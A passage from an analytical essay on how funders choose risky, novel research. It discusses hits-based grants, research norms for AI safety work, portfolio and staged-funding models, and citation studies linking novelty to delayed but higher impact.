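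Several commenters thought this described a process without giving a reason. One pointed out that a hits-based funder still has to say specifically why a grant might turn out to be very valuable. To justify a $500,000 grant, success has to be worth at least $5 million if its chance is 10%, and at least $50 million if its chance is 1%. Calling a grant hits-based may excuse the applicant's lack of experience, but it also concedes that success is unlikely, which weakens the case for the grant until someone explains what success would be worth.

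The investigator may have had good reasons that he couldn't publish, and Open Philanthropy had never promised to justify every grant in public. About six months later, a commenter with no part in the grant wrote that Helena's recent work "basically fully justifies the grant", but held that failure would have been weak evidence against it at most. A funder who reasons like this can count every success in a grant's favor and dismiss every failure as bad luck. A funder can avoid this by writing down, before paying out the grant, what success would look like and how likely it is. Another commenter suggested that trusted outsiders could read the file in confidence and publish only two scores from one to seven, rating how appropriate the secrecy was and how reasonable the decision was.

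### Standards for the work

A funder can also ask for reliable work without considering the researcher's reputation. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code for doing so. Navaie argues that ordinary machine learning rewards good average performance, whereas a safety researcher has to show that something terrible will not happen. On this view, the 0.1% of cases that failed a safety test are more informative than the 99.9% score.

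The code has eight principles. Researchers should register their hypotheses and release code and data before publication, report failures along with successes, and disclose funding and conflicts of interest. Their claims should be no stronger than their evidence, and any major safety claim should survive at least one independent team's attempt to break it. Researchers should also keep their data and models available, publish critical reviews alongside papers, maintain a running list of what they don't know, and label conjecture as conjecture.

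Few idea generators could do all this for every idea, and Navaie doesn't ask them to. The duties grow as people rely more on a claim. Early conceptual work need only label its conjectures, list its uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. An experimental claim that steers other people's research needs an analysis plan, full reporting and the materials for a replication. A claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk needs an independent check, and a claim used to justify releasing an AI system must meet the whole code. A researcher could therefore propose a speculative idea with little evidence, but would owe more as others began to rely on it.

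To see how far alignment papers already meet such standards, Navaie checked ten of them for five signs of good practice. Four were about training models on human preferences, three about attacking or evaluating models for safety, two about models' internal mechanisms, and one about robustness.

| What Navaie looked for | Papers out of ten | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 17–69% |
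| Transparency and disclosure | 1 | 2–40% |
| Independent verification of the central claim | 0 | 0–28% |
| Explicit discussion of remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 | 60–98% |
| Complete reporting | 1 | 2–40% |

Navaie puts the most emphasis on the finding that none of the ten papers counted as verified, and concludes that independent verification can't be common in the field. Ten papers are too few to support a firm conclusion, as the wide intervals show, and the intervals also assume the papers are a random sample. Navaie was the only person who coded them, so nobody knows whether a second reader would agree. The papers also counted as verified only if they cited a replication, audit or outside attack that tested their central claim. Authors can rarely cite a replication of a result they are just announcing, so even a field that replicated everything a year later would score poorly.

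The result for worst-case testing depends heavily on which papers Navaie chose. Only four of the ten papers reported it, and all four came from the safety-evaluation and robustness groups, whose research is about attacking models. A sample with more papers on attacks would have produced a higher figure. Navaie calls the results indicative and is preparing a study of at least thirty papers with two coders.

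Navaie also scored eight influential papers against the full code, from 0 (absent) to 2 (met). A second coder scored three of them and agreed on 83% of the scores, which suggests that others can use the scheme. The article states that independent verification scored near zero in every group, but the group averages it reports for that principle range from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means strong internal checks without outside replication, so some of the low scores went to careful teams.

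Nobody yet knows whether papers that follow the code are more often right. Navaie says it is "not a validated intervention" and proposes a trial in which a conference, funder or laboratory would adopt it for one group of projects and compare them with others. Navaie also wants funders to set aside 5–10% of their safety-research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims. This would pay for checking without requiring the person who had the idea to be good at checking it. But Navaie concedes that the code's demands for registration and very strong proof might slow innovation or deter exploratory research.

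## The case for a mixed portfolio

Under Navaie's code, a claim must meet a higher standard as more people rely on it. Supporters of a mixed portfolio would apply a similar rule to grants, funding an undeveloped idea on little evidence but requiring much more for a large project. They would also judge a funder by the combined results of its grants. An applicant with one striking idea and a weak track record might then get money as one of several risky bets, alongside safer grants.

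The economists Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers made this case for public research agencies in 2021. Agencies usually review proposals one by one, rank them by score and fund them in order until the money runs out. Investors try not to buy shares that way, because they may end up with shares that all fall at once. The economists thought that reviewing proposals individually made cautious agencies even more cautious. They suggested that panels sort proposals into high-risk and moderate-risk groups and choose some from each.

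Funders that set aside money for risky work usually set aside only a small amount. The US National Institutes of Health set up four programmes that fund bold research without requiring preliminary data. According to *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025), these programmes account for about 0.15% of what the agency spends on outside researchers, and roughly one application in twenty succeeds.

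### Fifty grants

Suppose a funder can make fifty grants of equal size. A safe grant always yields one unit of value. A risky grant has a 5% chance of yielding 30 units and otherwise yields nothing, so it is worth 1.5 units on average. These figures are invented, but studies of publications do find that novel work has more variable results.

If the values of successful grants add up, fifty risky grants have an expected value of 75 units, against 50 for fifty safe ones. The chance that none of the risky grants succeeds is 0.95^50, or about 8%. There is a 28% chance that at most one succeeds, which would leave the funder worse off than if it had made only safe grants. A funder that can afford only ten risky grants has a 60% chance that none succeeds.

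A small funder's failures are therefore weak evidence about its judgement. Manifund's regrantors have made about fifteen grants each. If all of those were risky bets at these odds, a typical regrantor would have a 46% chance of having no successes, but the chance that all 331 of the group's grants failed would be less than one in twenty million.

This version of the example doesn't favour a mixture, however. If hits add up and the funder cares only about the average total, it should make fifty risky grants and no safe ones. Buzzacchi (2022, *Combining portfolios of risky research projects within a science of science funding*) argues that reviewing projects one by one is sound when they succeed or fail independently. He adds that research is a public good, so several funders with lopsided portfolios can balance one another. Ryan Kidd used similar reasoning when he backed PIBBSS because other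 institutions were neglecting its kind of work.

The answer changes if the risky projects are substitutes. Suppose they all attempt the same thing, such as a dependable test of whether a language model is lying, and a second success adds nothing. The nth risky grant then adds value only if the previous n − 1 have all failed, so its expected value is 1.5 × 0.95^(n−1) units. The eighth is worth 1.05 units and the ninth 0.995, slightly less than a safe grant. The best choice is therefore eight risky grants and 42 safe ones, with an expected value of 52.1 units, compared with 27.7 for fifty risky grants.

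The best mixture beats fifty safe grants by two units, so a funder in this position gains little from taking risks and loses a lot by taking too many. Most real fields fall between the two versions. A second test for lying would have some value to alignment researchers even if the first worked, because they could check each against the other.

### Failing together

So far the risky grants have succeeded or failed independently. Suppose instead that they all rest on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each grant has a 10% chance of a hit, and if it is false, none can succeed. Each grant still has a 5% chance overall, and the expected value of fifty grants is still 75 units. But the chance of no hit at all rises from 8% to about 50%, and making more grants of the same kind can't bring it below 50%.

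| What the funder assumes | Fifty safe | Fifty risky | Best choice | Chance of no hit in fifty risky grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits add up, grants independent | 50 | 75 | 50 risky (75) | 8% |
| Hits add up, one shared assumption | 50 | 75 | 50 risky (75) | 50% |
| Only the first hit counts, grants independent | 50 | 27.7 | 8 risky, 42 safe (52.1) | 8% |
| Only the first hit counts, one shared assumption | 50 | 14.9 | 4 risky, 46 safe (51.2) | 50% |

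The funder can reduce the danger by spreading its grants over different assumptions. If 25 grants depended on one assumption and 25 on another, unrelated one, the chance of no hit would be about 29%. With five unrelated assumptions and ten grants on each, it would be about 14%.

In practice, shared assumptions may be hard to see. Buzzacchi lists some likely sources: projects that use the same methods, researchers who draw on the same body of knowledge, and teams that share facilities. By contrast, he gives the example of a problem about partial differential equations that John Nash and Ennio De Giorgi solved separately, by different methods, in the 1950s. A funder who wanted the problem solved would have done well to pay both. Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers mention a source that funders create themselves when they require convincing preliminary findings from every successful applicant.

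Alignment projects may share the assumption that AI systems will be able to help align their successors. Coefficient Giving's $160 million award to Resolution depends heavily on this assumption, and Kidd backed PIBBSS partly in case it was false. Projects can also share a weakness because of funders' taste. If the same few people choose all the moonshots, the projects may look quite different but still share those people's blind spots.

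A few funders try to assemble varied sets of projects. The European Innovation Council (2026), which supports early technology in the EU, awarded €118 million to 30 projects in April under its Pathfinder Challenges scheme. Each challenge has a programme manager and a portfolio of competing or complementary approaches. One 2026 challenge concerns trustworthy AI, and Innovation Bridge reports that its winners should vary by capability, technology and application.

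Such funders are still unusual. In *Being right or fair*, a paper for the European Commission, the economist Erik Canton recommended portfolio theory for funding decisions and noted that nobody used it in practice. The Commission has since begun to experiment with it, according to Science|Business.

A strong proposal may lose to a weaker one because the funder already has similar projects, and the rejected applicant will reasonably feel cheated. Canton's title refers to this difficulty. Portfolio theory doesn't necessarily help unusual applicants either. Buzzacchi points out that a project's correlation with the others counts against it, so a risky proposal that resembles the rest of the portfolio would become less attractive.

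Franzoni and Veugelers think a portfolio approach suits research with a definite mission, where a funder pays for several routes to the same goal at once, as the American defence research agency DARPA does. Alignment has such a mission, but DARPA's method also depends on measurable goals and visible progress towards them, which alignment mostly lacks.

### Dividing the work

Philosophers of science have asked a similar question about allocating researchers instead of money. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Philip Kitcher imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule, either by X-ray crystallography or by guessing and building models. Everyone agreed that crystallography gave any individual the better chance, so every chemist, being rational, chose it. The structure remained unsolved.

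His point was that the best choice for each researcher may be a bad choice for the community. He assumed that a method's chance of success rises quickly with the first few workers and then levels off. If n people use a method, the chance is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the method's underlying promise and k measures how quickly it responds to effort. He also assumed, to keep the algebra simple, that the two methods could not both succeed. The community then does best if the number of people on the better method is

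n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

where N is the total number of workers.

With fifty workers, p₁ = 0.6, p₂ = 0.3 and k = 0.1, the formula puts 28 people on the better method and 22 on the worse one, which gives the community an 83% chance of finding the structure. If all fifty used the better method, the chance would be 60%. With only five workers, though, all five should use the better method.

Kitcher also tried a version in which a method makes little progress until it has a critical mass of workers. In that version, a community too small to bring even one method to full strength should put everyone on the better one. This matters for alignment funders with modest budgets, because one grant to each of thirty agendas might leave them all with too few people.

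If Kitcher is right, some researchers should work on ideas that they and their colleagues think will probably fail. He mentions the geologist Alexander du Toit, who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move continents. Such a researcher will usually have a worse track record than an equally able colleague using the better method. The philosopher Johanna Thoma found much the same in a model that divides scientists into explorers, who look for novel results, and extractors, who work close to what others have already found. The two groups gain from cooperating, but the explorers always find fewer significant results. She suggests that scientists may keep exploring only because their peers give extra credit for novelty.

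In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens argued that science's practice of giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first distributes researchers especially well when later successes add little to the first one. The fifty-grant example favours eight risky grants in the same situation.

Funders and researchers can also create variety by accident. Kevin Zollman (2010) modelled scientists who choose between two options and learn from their own results and some of their colleagues'. When everyone sees all the results, an unlucky early run can lead the whole community to abandon the better option. Either limiting what the scientists see or giving them stubborn initial beliefs can prevent this, but with both at once they may never agree on the right answer. Disagreement is therefore useful for a while, but funders who support it should also want it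 to end.

The philosopher Adrian Currie's *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* applies this literature to the study of threats to humanity's survival. Currie contrasts cold searches, in which researchers methodically try solutions close to what they already believe, with hot searches, in which they jump to distant ones. He thinks scientific careers reward cold searches, while existential risks, which are mostly unprecedented and complex, call for hot ones. He wants a field's standards and incentives to fit the problem it faces, and calls such a science "well-adapted".

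Currie also observes that a community can be creative without creative members, because cautious people who start from very different beliefs will together explore a wide range of ideas. A funder could therefore get variety by backing careful researchers from several traditions, which is close to what PIBBSS does when it recruits neuroscientists and lawyers. A community of bold people can still be uncreative if it loses the information about what they tried, so a funder who backs bold researchers needs them to report their failures.

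Kitcher assumed that everyone could recognise a correct answer once his chemists found it, but alignment researchers can't rely on this. If nobody can tell which proposal for controlling a superhuman system works, a community can divide its effort perfectly among the proposals and still not know which one to use.

### Small grants first

A funder can make a small grant first and a larger one only if the results are encouraging. DARPA gave Moderna a "seedling" grant of $0.7 million for its work on messenger RNA, then an award of up to $24.6 million in 2013. The California Institute of Technology ran a programme for its own staff, who submitted a short proposal, heard back within days, and could receive $25,000 to $250,000 a year for two years. Franzoni and colleagues describe the programme as a way to collect the preliminary findings that ordinary funders require.

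Staging can greatly increase the expected value in the fifty-grant example. Suppose a pilot costs a fifth as much as a full grant, never rules out a future hit, and exposes four in five of the failures. The money for fifty grants would then pay for about 128 pilots and for completing the 31 or so projects that passed. The funder could expect about six hits, worth about 190 units instead of 75. Even if the pilot wrongly ruled out half of the future hits, the expected value would be about 100 units.

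But if the pilot didn't help predict which projects would succeed, and the same share passed by chance, the funder could expect about 46 units, less than it would get from fifty safe grants. This could well happen with the kind of untested theory that Nora Ammann complained about, because a six-month pilot might measure little more than how well the researcher writes reports. Researchers who expect an early check may also choose safer questions, which is one reason some funders commit to people for many years.

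The calculation also holds only if there are 128 risky proposals as good as the first fifty. Buzzacchi warns that good projects are in limited supply, so a funder who adds more grants will probably lower their average quality. Somebody must also read all the proposals and judge the pilots, and people who can do that are already scarce.

Franzoni and Veugelers say that funding projects in stages works best when they can start small and reach a clear milestone quickly. They say few projects in the natural sciences qualify because so many need expensive equipment. Much alignment research needs only salaries and some computing power, so it can start small more easily than it can reach a clear milestone quickly.

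In a comment on *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Ammann proposed a way to match support to the maturity of an idea. She borrowed engineers' scale of technology readiness levels, which runs from 1, when someone has observed the basic principle, to 9, when the finished system works in normal use. She wanted PIBBSS to take ambitious ideas at levels 1 to 3 and bring them to levels 5 to 7, where outsiders can assess them. She thought there were few places, if any, where people could quickly test and revise ideas at the lowest levels.

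She didn't define the individual levels, so two judges might grade the same idea differently. Her best example was Adam Shai's work on interpreting AI models, but she said his ideas were already fairly mature when PIBBSS began to support them. His work is therefore weak evidence that a programme can take an idea from the bottom of the scale to the middle.

PIBBSS already applies different standards to different kinds of support. Its research director, Lucas Teixeira, said the summer fellowship was meant to have more variable results than the longer affiliateship, and that a committee screened fellowship applicants before mentors made the final choice. Affiliateships went to people whose work more closely fitted the tastes of Teixeira and a few colleagues. Starting with the more variable program makes sense if it produces good evidence about its fellows, but this approach also means that the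 people who get the longest support are those most likely to share their judges' assumptions.

### People who propose and people who check

If ideas need different treatment at different stages, they may also need different people. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Disagreeables and Assessors*, Gooen (2021) divided many interesting intellectuals into two types. Disagreeables are bold and inventive, quick to say that everyone else is wrong, and often wrong themselves. Assessors are well calibrated, so things they are 80% sure of turn out to be true about 80% of the time, but they rarely have startling ideas. Gooen put Nietzsche and the economist Robin Hanson among the disagreeables, and Bertrand Russell and Barack Obama among the assessors.

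Gooen thought that ideally disagreeables would propose ideas and assessors would evaluate them, but he admitted this was very hard to arrange. Disagreeables sincerely believe their mistakes and argue for them persuasively, while assessors can be dull and easy to overlook. He also thought assessors could easily team up against disagreeables, as when a company fills up with managers. He gave some venture capitalists as an example of assessors who had learned to work with people who seemed slightly insane, since an investor's possible loss is limited.

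Will Bradshaw objected in the comments that idea generators are often overconfident but need not be disagreeable. Many of the most inventive scientists he had in mind were excited people with a thousand ideas they couldn't wait to try. He speculated that a new theory in a crowded field has to contradict people who are still around to fight back, whereas someone in a neglected field can go a long way without contradicting anybody. If so, a funder who takes combativeness as a sign of originality will choose the wrong people in a young field like alignment.

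Another commenter said that the first person she tried to classify had strong traits of both types. Gooen accepted that the types were ends of a spectrum, that one person could have the strengths of both, and that he was relying on anecdotes. He hoped somebody would test statistically whether the clusters existed.

The objections weaken Gooen's account of personalities more than his advice. A funder can pay one person to propose an idea and another to check it without believing that either could do only one job. The labels could do harm, though, if funders used them to excuse overconfidence in people classed as idea generators. An applicant who can both invent and assess ideas is worth more than either type, and a funder who believes in the types may not look for such applicants.

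### Choosing the risky grants

Someone still has to choose the eight risky grants in the portfolio. The fifty-grant example assumes that risky projects succeed 5% of the time. If the true rate were 3%, each risky grant would be worth 0.9 units, and the funder should make none.

Risky research does not always have a payoff high enough to justify the risk. Investors can usually expect a higher return from a riskier share because its price falls until it is worth buying. Buzzacchi points out that no market adjusts prices this way for research proposals, so a project can be very likely to fail and also worth little if it succeeds. Franzoni and Veugelers, who want agencies to be bolder, agree that many risky or novel proposals have no real potential for a breakthrough. They consider it an open question whether a process more welcoming to such proposals would fund more of the ones with that potential.

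Better estimates would help, but funders often have no basis for them. *Uncertainty and risk-taking in science* (Franzoni, 2022) distinguishes projects with a high risk of failure from those under radical uncertainty, where reviewers can't sensibly attach a probability. A new method for controlling superhuman AI probably belongs in the second group. When reviewers do produce estimates, they will tend to choose proposals they have overrated. Research by Eeva Vilkkumaa and colleagues, which Buzzacchi discusses, suggests that re-evaluating a small share of the proposals can do much to correct this.

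Kidd, who didn't feel able to judge speculative research himself, urged PIBBSS to publish its selection process and invite criticism. The leader of that year's fellowship agreed that this was important and that PIBBSS didn't do it very well.

A mixed portfolio limits the loss from bad judgement. If only the first hit counts and the true success rate is 3%, a funder who makes eight risky grants and 42 safe ones can expect 48.5 units, 1.5 fewer than with 50 safe grants. But the funder may never discover the mistake. If one funder's risky projects succeed 5% of the time and another's succeed 3% of the time, and each funder makes 50 independent risky grants, there is a 40% chance that the second will have at least as many hits as the first.

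## Whether novel work is riskier and slower to be recognised

The fifty-grant example assumed that unusual projects usually fail and occasionally succeed on a large scale. Nobody has measured this for alignment grants, but researchers have tested a version of it for scientific papers. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) scored the novelty of 661,643 research articles from 2001, across all fields, and counted their citations up to 2015.

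### Scoring a paper by the journals it cites

Wang and colleagues treated each journal as a body of knowledge. A paper counted as novel if its reference list included two journals that no paper since 1980 had cited together. A new pair counted for more when papers rarely cited the two journals alongside the same other journals.

Suppose a paper on hospital waiting times cites a nursing journal, a queueing-theory journal and a statistics journal. Earlier papers have cited the statistics journal with each of the others, but none has cited the nursing and queueing journals together, so one of the three pairs is new. To find the distance between them, look at the previous three years. Papers cited the nursing journal three times with the statistics journal, four times with a medical journal and never with a mathematics journal. They cited the queueing journal three times with the statistics journal,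 never with the medical journal and four times with the mathematics journal. The similarity of the two journals is the cosine of the angle between (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 4):

(3×3 + 4×0 + 0×4) / (5 × 5) = 0.36

The new pair's difficulty is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. It is the only new pair, so this is also the paper's novelty score. A second new pair with a difficulty of 0.9 would raise the score to 1.54.

For example, Peter Klein and colleagues found that valproic acid, an old epilepsy drug, blocks an enzyme that helps keep genes switched off, which suggested a use against cancer. Their paper cited 42 journals, which make 861 pairs. Nine of the pairs were new, and most of those joined a journal on gene expression to journals on psychiatry and drugs. The paper's novelty score of 6.89 put it in the top 1% of its field.

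About 89% of the articles scored zero. Wang and colleagues called the top 1% in each field "highly novel" and the other papers with new pairs "moderately novel". They compared both groups with the papers that scored zero, adjusting for field, number of authors, international collaboration and the length of the reference list. To exclude trivial combinations, they ignored the less-cited half of all journals and counted a new pair only if another paper reused it within three years. The reuse rule uses information from after publication to score a paper's novelty at publication, but the main results held without it.

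### Risk, reward and delay

Compared with papers without new pairs, highly novel papers had 18% higher odds of reaching the most-cited tenth of their field, rather than the middle 80%, and 15% higher odds of falling into the least-cited tenth. Moderately novel papers were also more likely to reach the most-cited tenth, but slightly less likely to fall into the least-cited tenth.

The extra risk is modest. In the statistical model that Wang and colleagues used, the variance of citations is μ + αμ², where μ is the average and α measures dispersion. For highly novel papers, α was 18% higher and μ was 16% higher. That makes the standard deviation roughly 26% larger, but only about 9% larger relative to the average. These results don't show that novel research is as risky as the risky grants in the fifty-grant example, 95% of which yielded nothing.

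The advantage was greater among the most-cited papers. Over fifteen years, highly novel papers had 57% higher odds of being among the 1% most cited in their field, and moderately novel papers had 13% higher odds. A paper that would otherwise have had a 1% chance would have about a 1.6% chance if it were highly novel. In a 2016 summary of an earlier version, Wang and colleagues put the increase for highly novel papers at 40%, so its exact size depends on details of the analysis.

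Novel papers took longer to overtake other papers in citations. Delayed recognition means that work attracts few citations at first and many later. Wang's team looked for it by varying the citation window, the number of years after publication over which they counted citations.

| Citation window | Highly novel: odds of reaching the top 1% | Moderately novel: odds of reaching the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
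| 1 year | 27% lower | 24% lower |
| 2 years | 25% lower | 19% lower |
| 3 years | no clear difference | 10% lower |
| 4 years | 15% higher | 7% lower |
| 5 years | 17% higher | no clear difference |
| 10 years | 43% higher | 9% higher |
| 15 years | 57% higher | 13% higher |

A funder who checked after two years would have concluded that novelty was a handicap. Many grants come up for renewal at about that point.

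The later success came from citations in other fields. In their own field, highly novel papers were less likely than others to reach the top 1% by citations during the first several years, and no more likely after fifteen years. Their odds of being among the papers that other fields cited most were 95% higher. People in a novel paper's own field may therefore be poor judges of how useful it will be.

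Novel papers also appeared in less prominent journals. A journal's impact factor is roughly the average number of citations its articles from the previous two years receive in the current year. After adjustment, highly novel papers were in journals with impact factors 17% lower than those of journals publishing comparable papers, and the gap for moderately novel papers was 10%. Before adjustment, novel papers were in journals with slightly higher impact factors. Wang's team suggested that editors who want a high impact factor may avoid papers that will attract few citations in two years. They also allowed that reviewers may be conservative, or that researchers may not send their novel papers to the top journals.

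The delay seems to be connected with the journal. When Wang and colleagues separated the top tenth of journals from the rest, the slow start appeared mainly in the top tenth, where their coefficients imply that highly novel papers had about 30% lower odds than conventional papers of being top-cited in the first two years. In the other journals, highly novel papers were about as likely as conventional ones to be top-cited after one year and much more likely after three. One possible explanation is that a novel paper in a lower-ranked journal is often better than the other papers there, because a conventional paper of the same quality would have got into a better journal.

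Most of the top 1% of papers were not novel by this measure. About 3.1% of highly novel papers reached the top 1%, compared with 1.5% of moderately novel papers and 0.9% of papers without new pairs. But papers without new pairs were so much more common that they made up about 81% of the top papers, while highly novel papers made up about 3%.

### Mostly conventional, with a few surprises

A few years earlier, Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, had studied which pairs of journals were cited together in 17.9 million papers. They looked for pairs that were rarer than expected by chance, whether or not they were new. To estimate how often each pair would appear by chance, they randomly shuffled the citations between papers, keeping the number that each paper gave and received. Suppose two journals are cited together 50 times a year on average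 after shuffling, with a standard deviation of 10, but 20 times in the real papers. The pair's score is (20 − 50)/10 = −3, which makes it atypical even though it is not new.

Each paper then has one score for each pair. Uzzi's team used the median score to indicate how conventional the paper was overall, and the tenth-percentile score to indicate how unusual its most unusual pairs were. They called a paper a hit if it was among the 5% most cited within eight years.

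Papers that were conventional overall but included some atypical pairs made up only 6.7% of the total, and 9.11% of them became hits. The hit rate was 5.82% for conventional papers without atypical pairs, 5.33% for papers with atypical pairs but a less conventional core, and 2.05% for papers with neither feature. Impact was highest around the 85th to 95th percentile of conventionality.

Uzzi's team gave Isaac Newton as an example of a scientist who presented a new idea in familiar terms. He used accepted geometry to present the laws of gravitation in the *Principia*, although the newly invented calculus had been important in working them out. If the team's results apply to grants, an applicant with one strange idea and a firm grasp of existing work is a better bet than one who rejects existing work. Alexander's argument for judging thinkers by their best idea doesn't distinguish between the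 two.

Wang's measure is much stricter about what counts as unusual. About 11% of papers in Wang's sample had a new pair, while about 41% of those in Uzzi's had a tenth-percentile pair that was rarer than chance. Uzzi's team also took account of the rest of the reference list, whereas Wang's score adds up only the new pairs. Uzzi's team studied hits, not failures or how long recognition took.

Wang and colleagues tested the two approaches together, using a later adaptation of Uzzi's score. Papers with first-ever pairs still started slowly, but papers with higher atypicality scores were more likely to be among the top-cited in the short run. The most atypical 1% of papers, however, also started slowly. The evidence for delayed recognition is therefore stronger for first-ever combinations than for unusual work in general.

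Ke, Pan and Mao (2025) largely reproduced Uzzi's result in *The geography of novel and atypical research*, using almost 38 million papers from a different database.

### Whether journal pairs measure novelty

The novelty score used by Wang's team depends on which journals a paper cites together, so a paper can raise its score just by working across two disciplines, while a new idea can go undetected if its references are familiar. The paper reporting Szegedy's discovery that tiny changes to a picture fool image classifiers could have scored zero if it had cited only the usual machine-learning sources. Wang's team acknowledged that breakthroughs can also come from a new observation or instrument, which their score would miss.

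*New and atypical combinations* (Fontana, Iori and colleagues, 2020) tested two measures of novelty on 230,854 physics articles, including some connected with Nobel prizes. Looking for first-ever combinations barely distinguished novel articles from others, while looking for atypical combinations overlapped with measuring interdisciplinarity. Fontana and colleagues wanted policymakers to reassess the evidence from both measures.

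Wang's team anticipated part of this criticism. About 96% of their new pairs crossed disciplines, but fewer than 8% of the pairs that crossed disciplines were new. New pairs are therefore much rarer than pairs that cross disciplines, but this doesn't prove that a new pair represents a new idea.

Novelty scores can also be tested against expert judgement. *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?* (Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues, 2019) compared scores with tags from F1000Prime, a service in which biomedical specialists recommend papers and tag them as, for example, "new finding" or "confirmation". In a sample of 23,206 papers, a one-standard-deviation rise in an Uzzi-type score went with 7% more "new finding" tags, 29% more "technical advance" tags and 59% more tags for a new drug target. Wang's score did badly, with higher scores going with slightly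 fewer "new finding" tags.

That result may be unfair to Wang's measure. Each new pair adds between 0 and 1 to Wang's score, so the total can't be negative, yet Bornmann's team reported scores as low as −152.86. They therefore didn't compute quite the measure that Wang's team had defined. The experts' labels are also coarse, since 70% of the papers had a "new finding" tag and a specialist had already recommended every paper in the sample.

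*Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures novelty using subject headings instead of journals. American medical librarians assign these headings to papers. The study scored a pair of headings as distant if papers rarely used them together, their meanings differed, or they were far apart in the librarians' classification. It then compared 874 papers that specialists had tagged as novel with similar papers without that tag. The tagged papers averaged 0.138 and the others 0.135, a difference that was not statistically significant. Papers tagged as having an interesting hypothesis scored higher, at 0.157 against 0.135.

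Zhao's team concluded that their measure agreed with experts better than Uzzi's, which was related to the "new finding" tag in the wrong direction. But they repeated the matching five times and pooled the results, so each tagged paper counts five times and the differences look more certain than they are. The scores could help in studying thousands of papers but would be nearly useless for deciding whether one applicant's work is novel.

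Newer measures look for new ideas in a paper's text. Reinhilde Veugelers, who helped design Wang's measure, has since worked on one with Arts and Melluso. Their 2023 slides, *Tracing the Endless Scientific Frontier in Publication Text*, list weaknesses of citation-based measures, including that authors may cite work that had little influence on them and that there was no established way to validate the scores. Their paper *Beyond Citations* used language processing to find where new ideas first appear. They checked the method on Nobel-winning papers, which should contain new ideas, and on literature reviews, which mostly should not. Papers that introduced new ideas attracted more citations, particularly when later authors reused the ideas, so the link between novelty and impact doesn't depend entirely on measuring novelty by journal pairs.

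### Citations and value

These impact results all treat citations as a sign of value. But researchers also cite themselves, powerful colleagues and people at prestigious institutions, and they favour recent or already well-cited work, as UChicago News' *New model reveals forgotten influencers* notes. *Triadic Novelty* (2025) argues that citation counts reward novelty that a field can easily absorb and undervalue ideas that depart from its dominant approach. If so, Wang's figures may understate the value of the most unconventional papers.

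Different kinds of novelty may also attract different numbers of citations. *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (2026) covers 15,322 articles in *Nature Communications*, which a language model sorted by whether their theory, methods or results were new. Articles with only new results attracted significantly more citations than articles that were new in all three ways. But the model put over 98% of the articles into one of those two groups, so it probably did not distinguish the three kinds of novelty very well.

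*Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers* (2025) measures influence with the disruption index as well as citation counts. A paper scores higher on the index when later authors cite it without citing the work it built on, which probably means that it changed the field's direction rather than extended existing work. A paper can have many citations but a low index if most later authors also cite the work it built on.

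Delay can also be measured directly with the "Sleeping Beauty" index, which *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) describes. The index measures how far a paper's yearly citations fall below a straight line from its citations in the year it appears to those in its best year. If a paper published in 2000 has no citations that year and peaks at 20 in 2010, the line gives 10 for 2005. If the paper had only two citations in 2005, it was eight short. The index measures delay for an individual paper, whereas Wang's team compared groups of papers over different windows. It can be calculated only in hindsight, so funders can't use it to predict which neglected paper will later be recognised.

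For this subject, the biggest gap in the evidence is that citations don't measure reliability. The paper that broke the 2018 image-classifier defences also cited them. Szegedy's paper could attract citations both for a sound finding and for an explanation that held up poorly. The studies of novelty therefore show that novel papers have more variable influence, but they provide no evidence on whether novel claims are more often wrong, which is what people who want reliability first are worried about.

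### Projects without papers, and papers without authors

Wang and Uzzi studied papers that had already got through funding, research and peer review. A funder has to choose among proposals, some of which will never lead to a paper.

This could reverse the conclusion. Suppose 50 of 100 novel projects and 90 of 100 conventional ones produce a paper. If 1.57% of the novel papers and 1% of the conventional ones become top-cited, the funder can expect 0.79 top-cited papers from the novel projects and 0.90 from the conventional ones. These publication rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The error could also go the other way, if funders and journals reject good novel work that would have become influential.

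The results also apply to papers rather than people. About 97 in 100 highly novel papers never reached the top 1%, so having written one is weak evidence of whether the author will have a hit. Wang's team left open who tends to produce novel research. Ke's team mention Trapido's finding that novel research doesn't always win its author acclaim at first, but that continuing to publish such work can make up for this. If that is generally true, a funder who supports an idea generator for one year may stop before the researcher's work is recognised.

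Wang's team warned that judging novelty by citations is particularly hard for junior researchers, because their papers have had too little time to be cited. A junior applicant with several novel papers and few citations may look the same as one with several bad papers. Whether a weak record predicts anything for researchers whose papers have had time to be cited is a separate question.

### What carries over to alignment

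None of these researchers studied alignment, and their methods would work badly there. Alignment researchers often publish preprints and forum posts, which a measure based on pairs of journals would miss. Ke's team left out conference papers and any references to them, although machine-learning researchers publish much of their most important work at conferences. Wang's results held in the physical sciences and engineering, a group that included computer science, but they came from journal articles published in 2001.

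Impact factors matter little in alignment, so that penalty on novelty probably matters little too. But readers and funders have other quick signals, such as forum votes, which arrive within days. LessWrong's yearly review is better because it waits at least a year, but in Wang's data highly novel papers were still well behind after one or two years.

The delay might be shorter or longer in alignment. Researchers can read a preprint the day it appears, and the field moves quickly, so good ideas may spread faster than they did in 2001. But if researchers mostly cite work from the past year or two, a paper they overlook at first may never get another chance. Some ideas also can't be tested until AI systems are more capable. These are guesses, and settling them would take a study of citations in alignment.

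A more serious difference is that Wang's novel papers owed their late success to researchers in other disciplines, whereas people working on neighbouring subjects in AI may not read one another. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) compared work on reward models, which score an AI system's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones, with work on metrics for evaluating generated text. The two are closely related, yet fewer than 10% of citations crossed from one to the other, and papers on reward models mostly cited each other.

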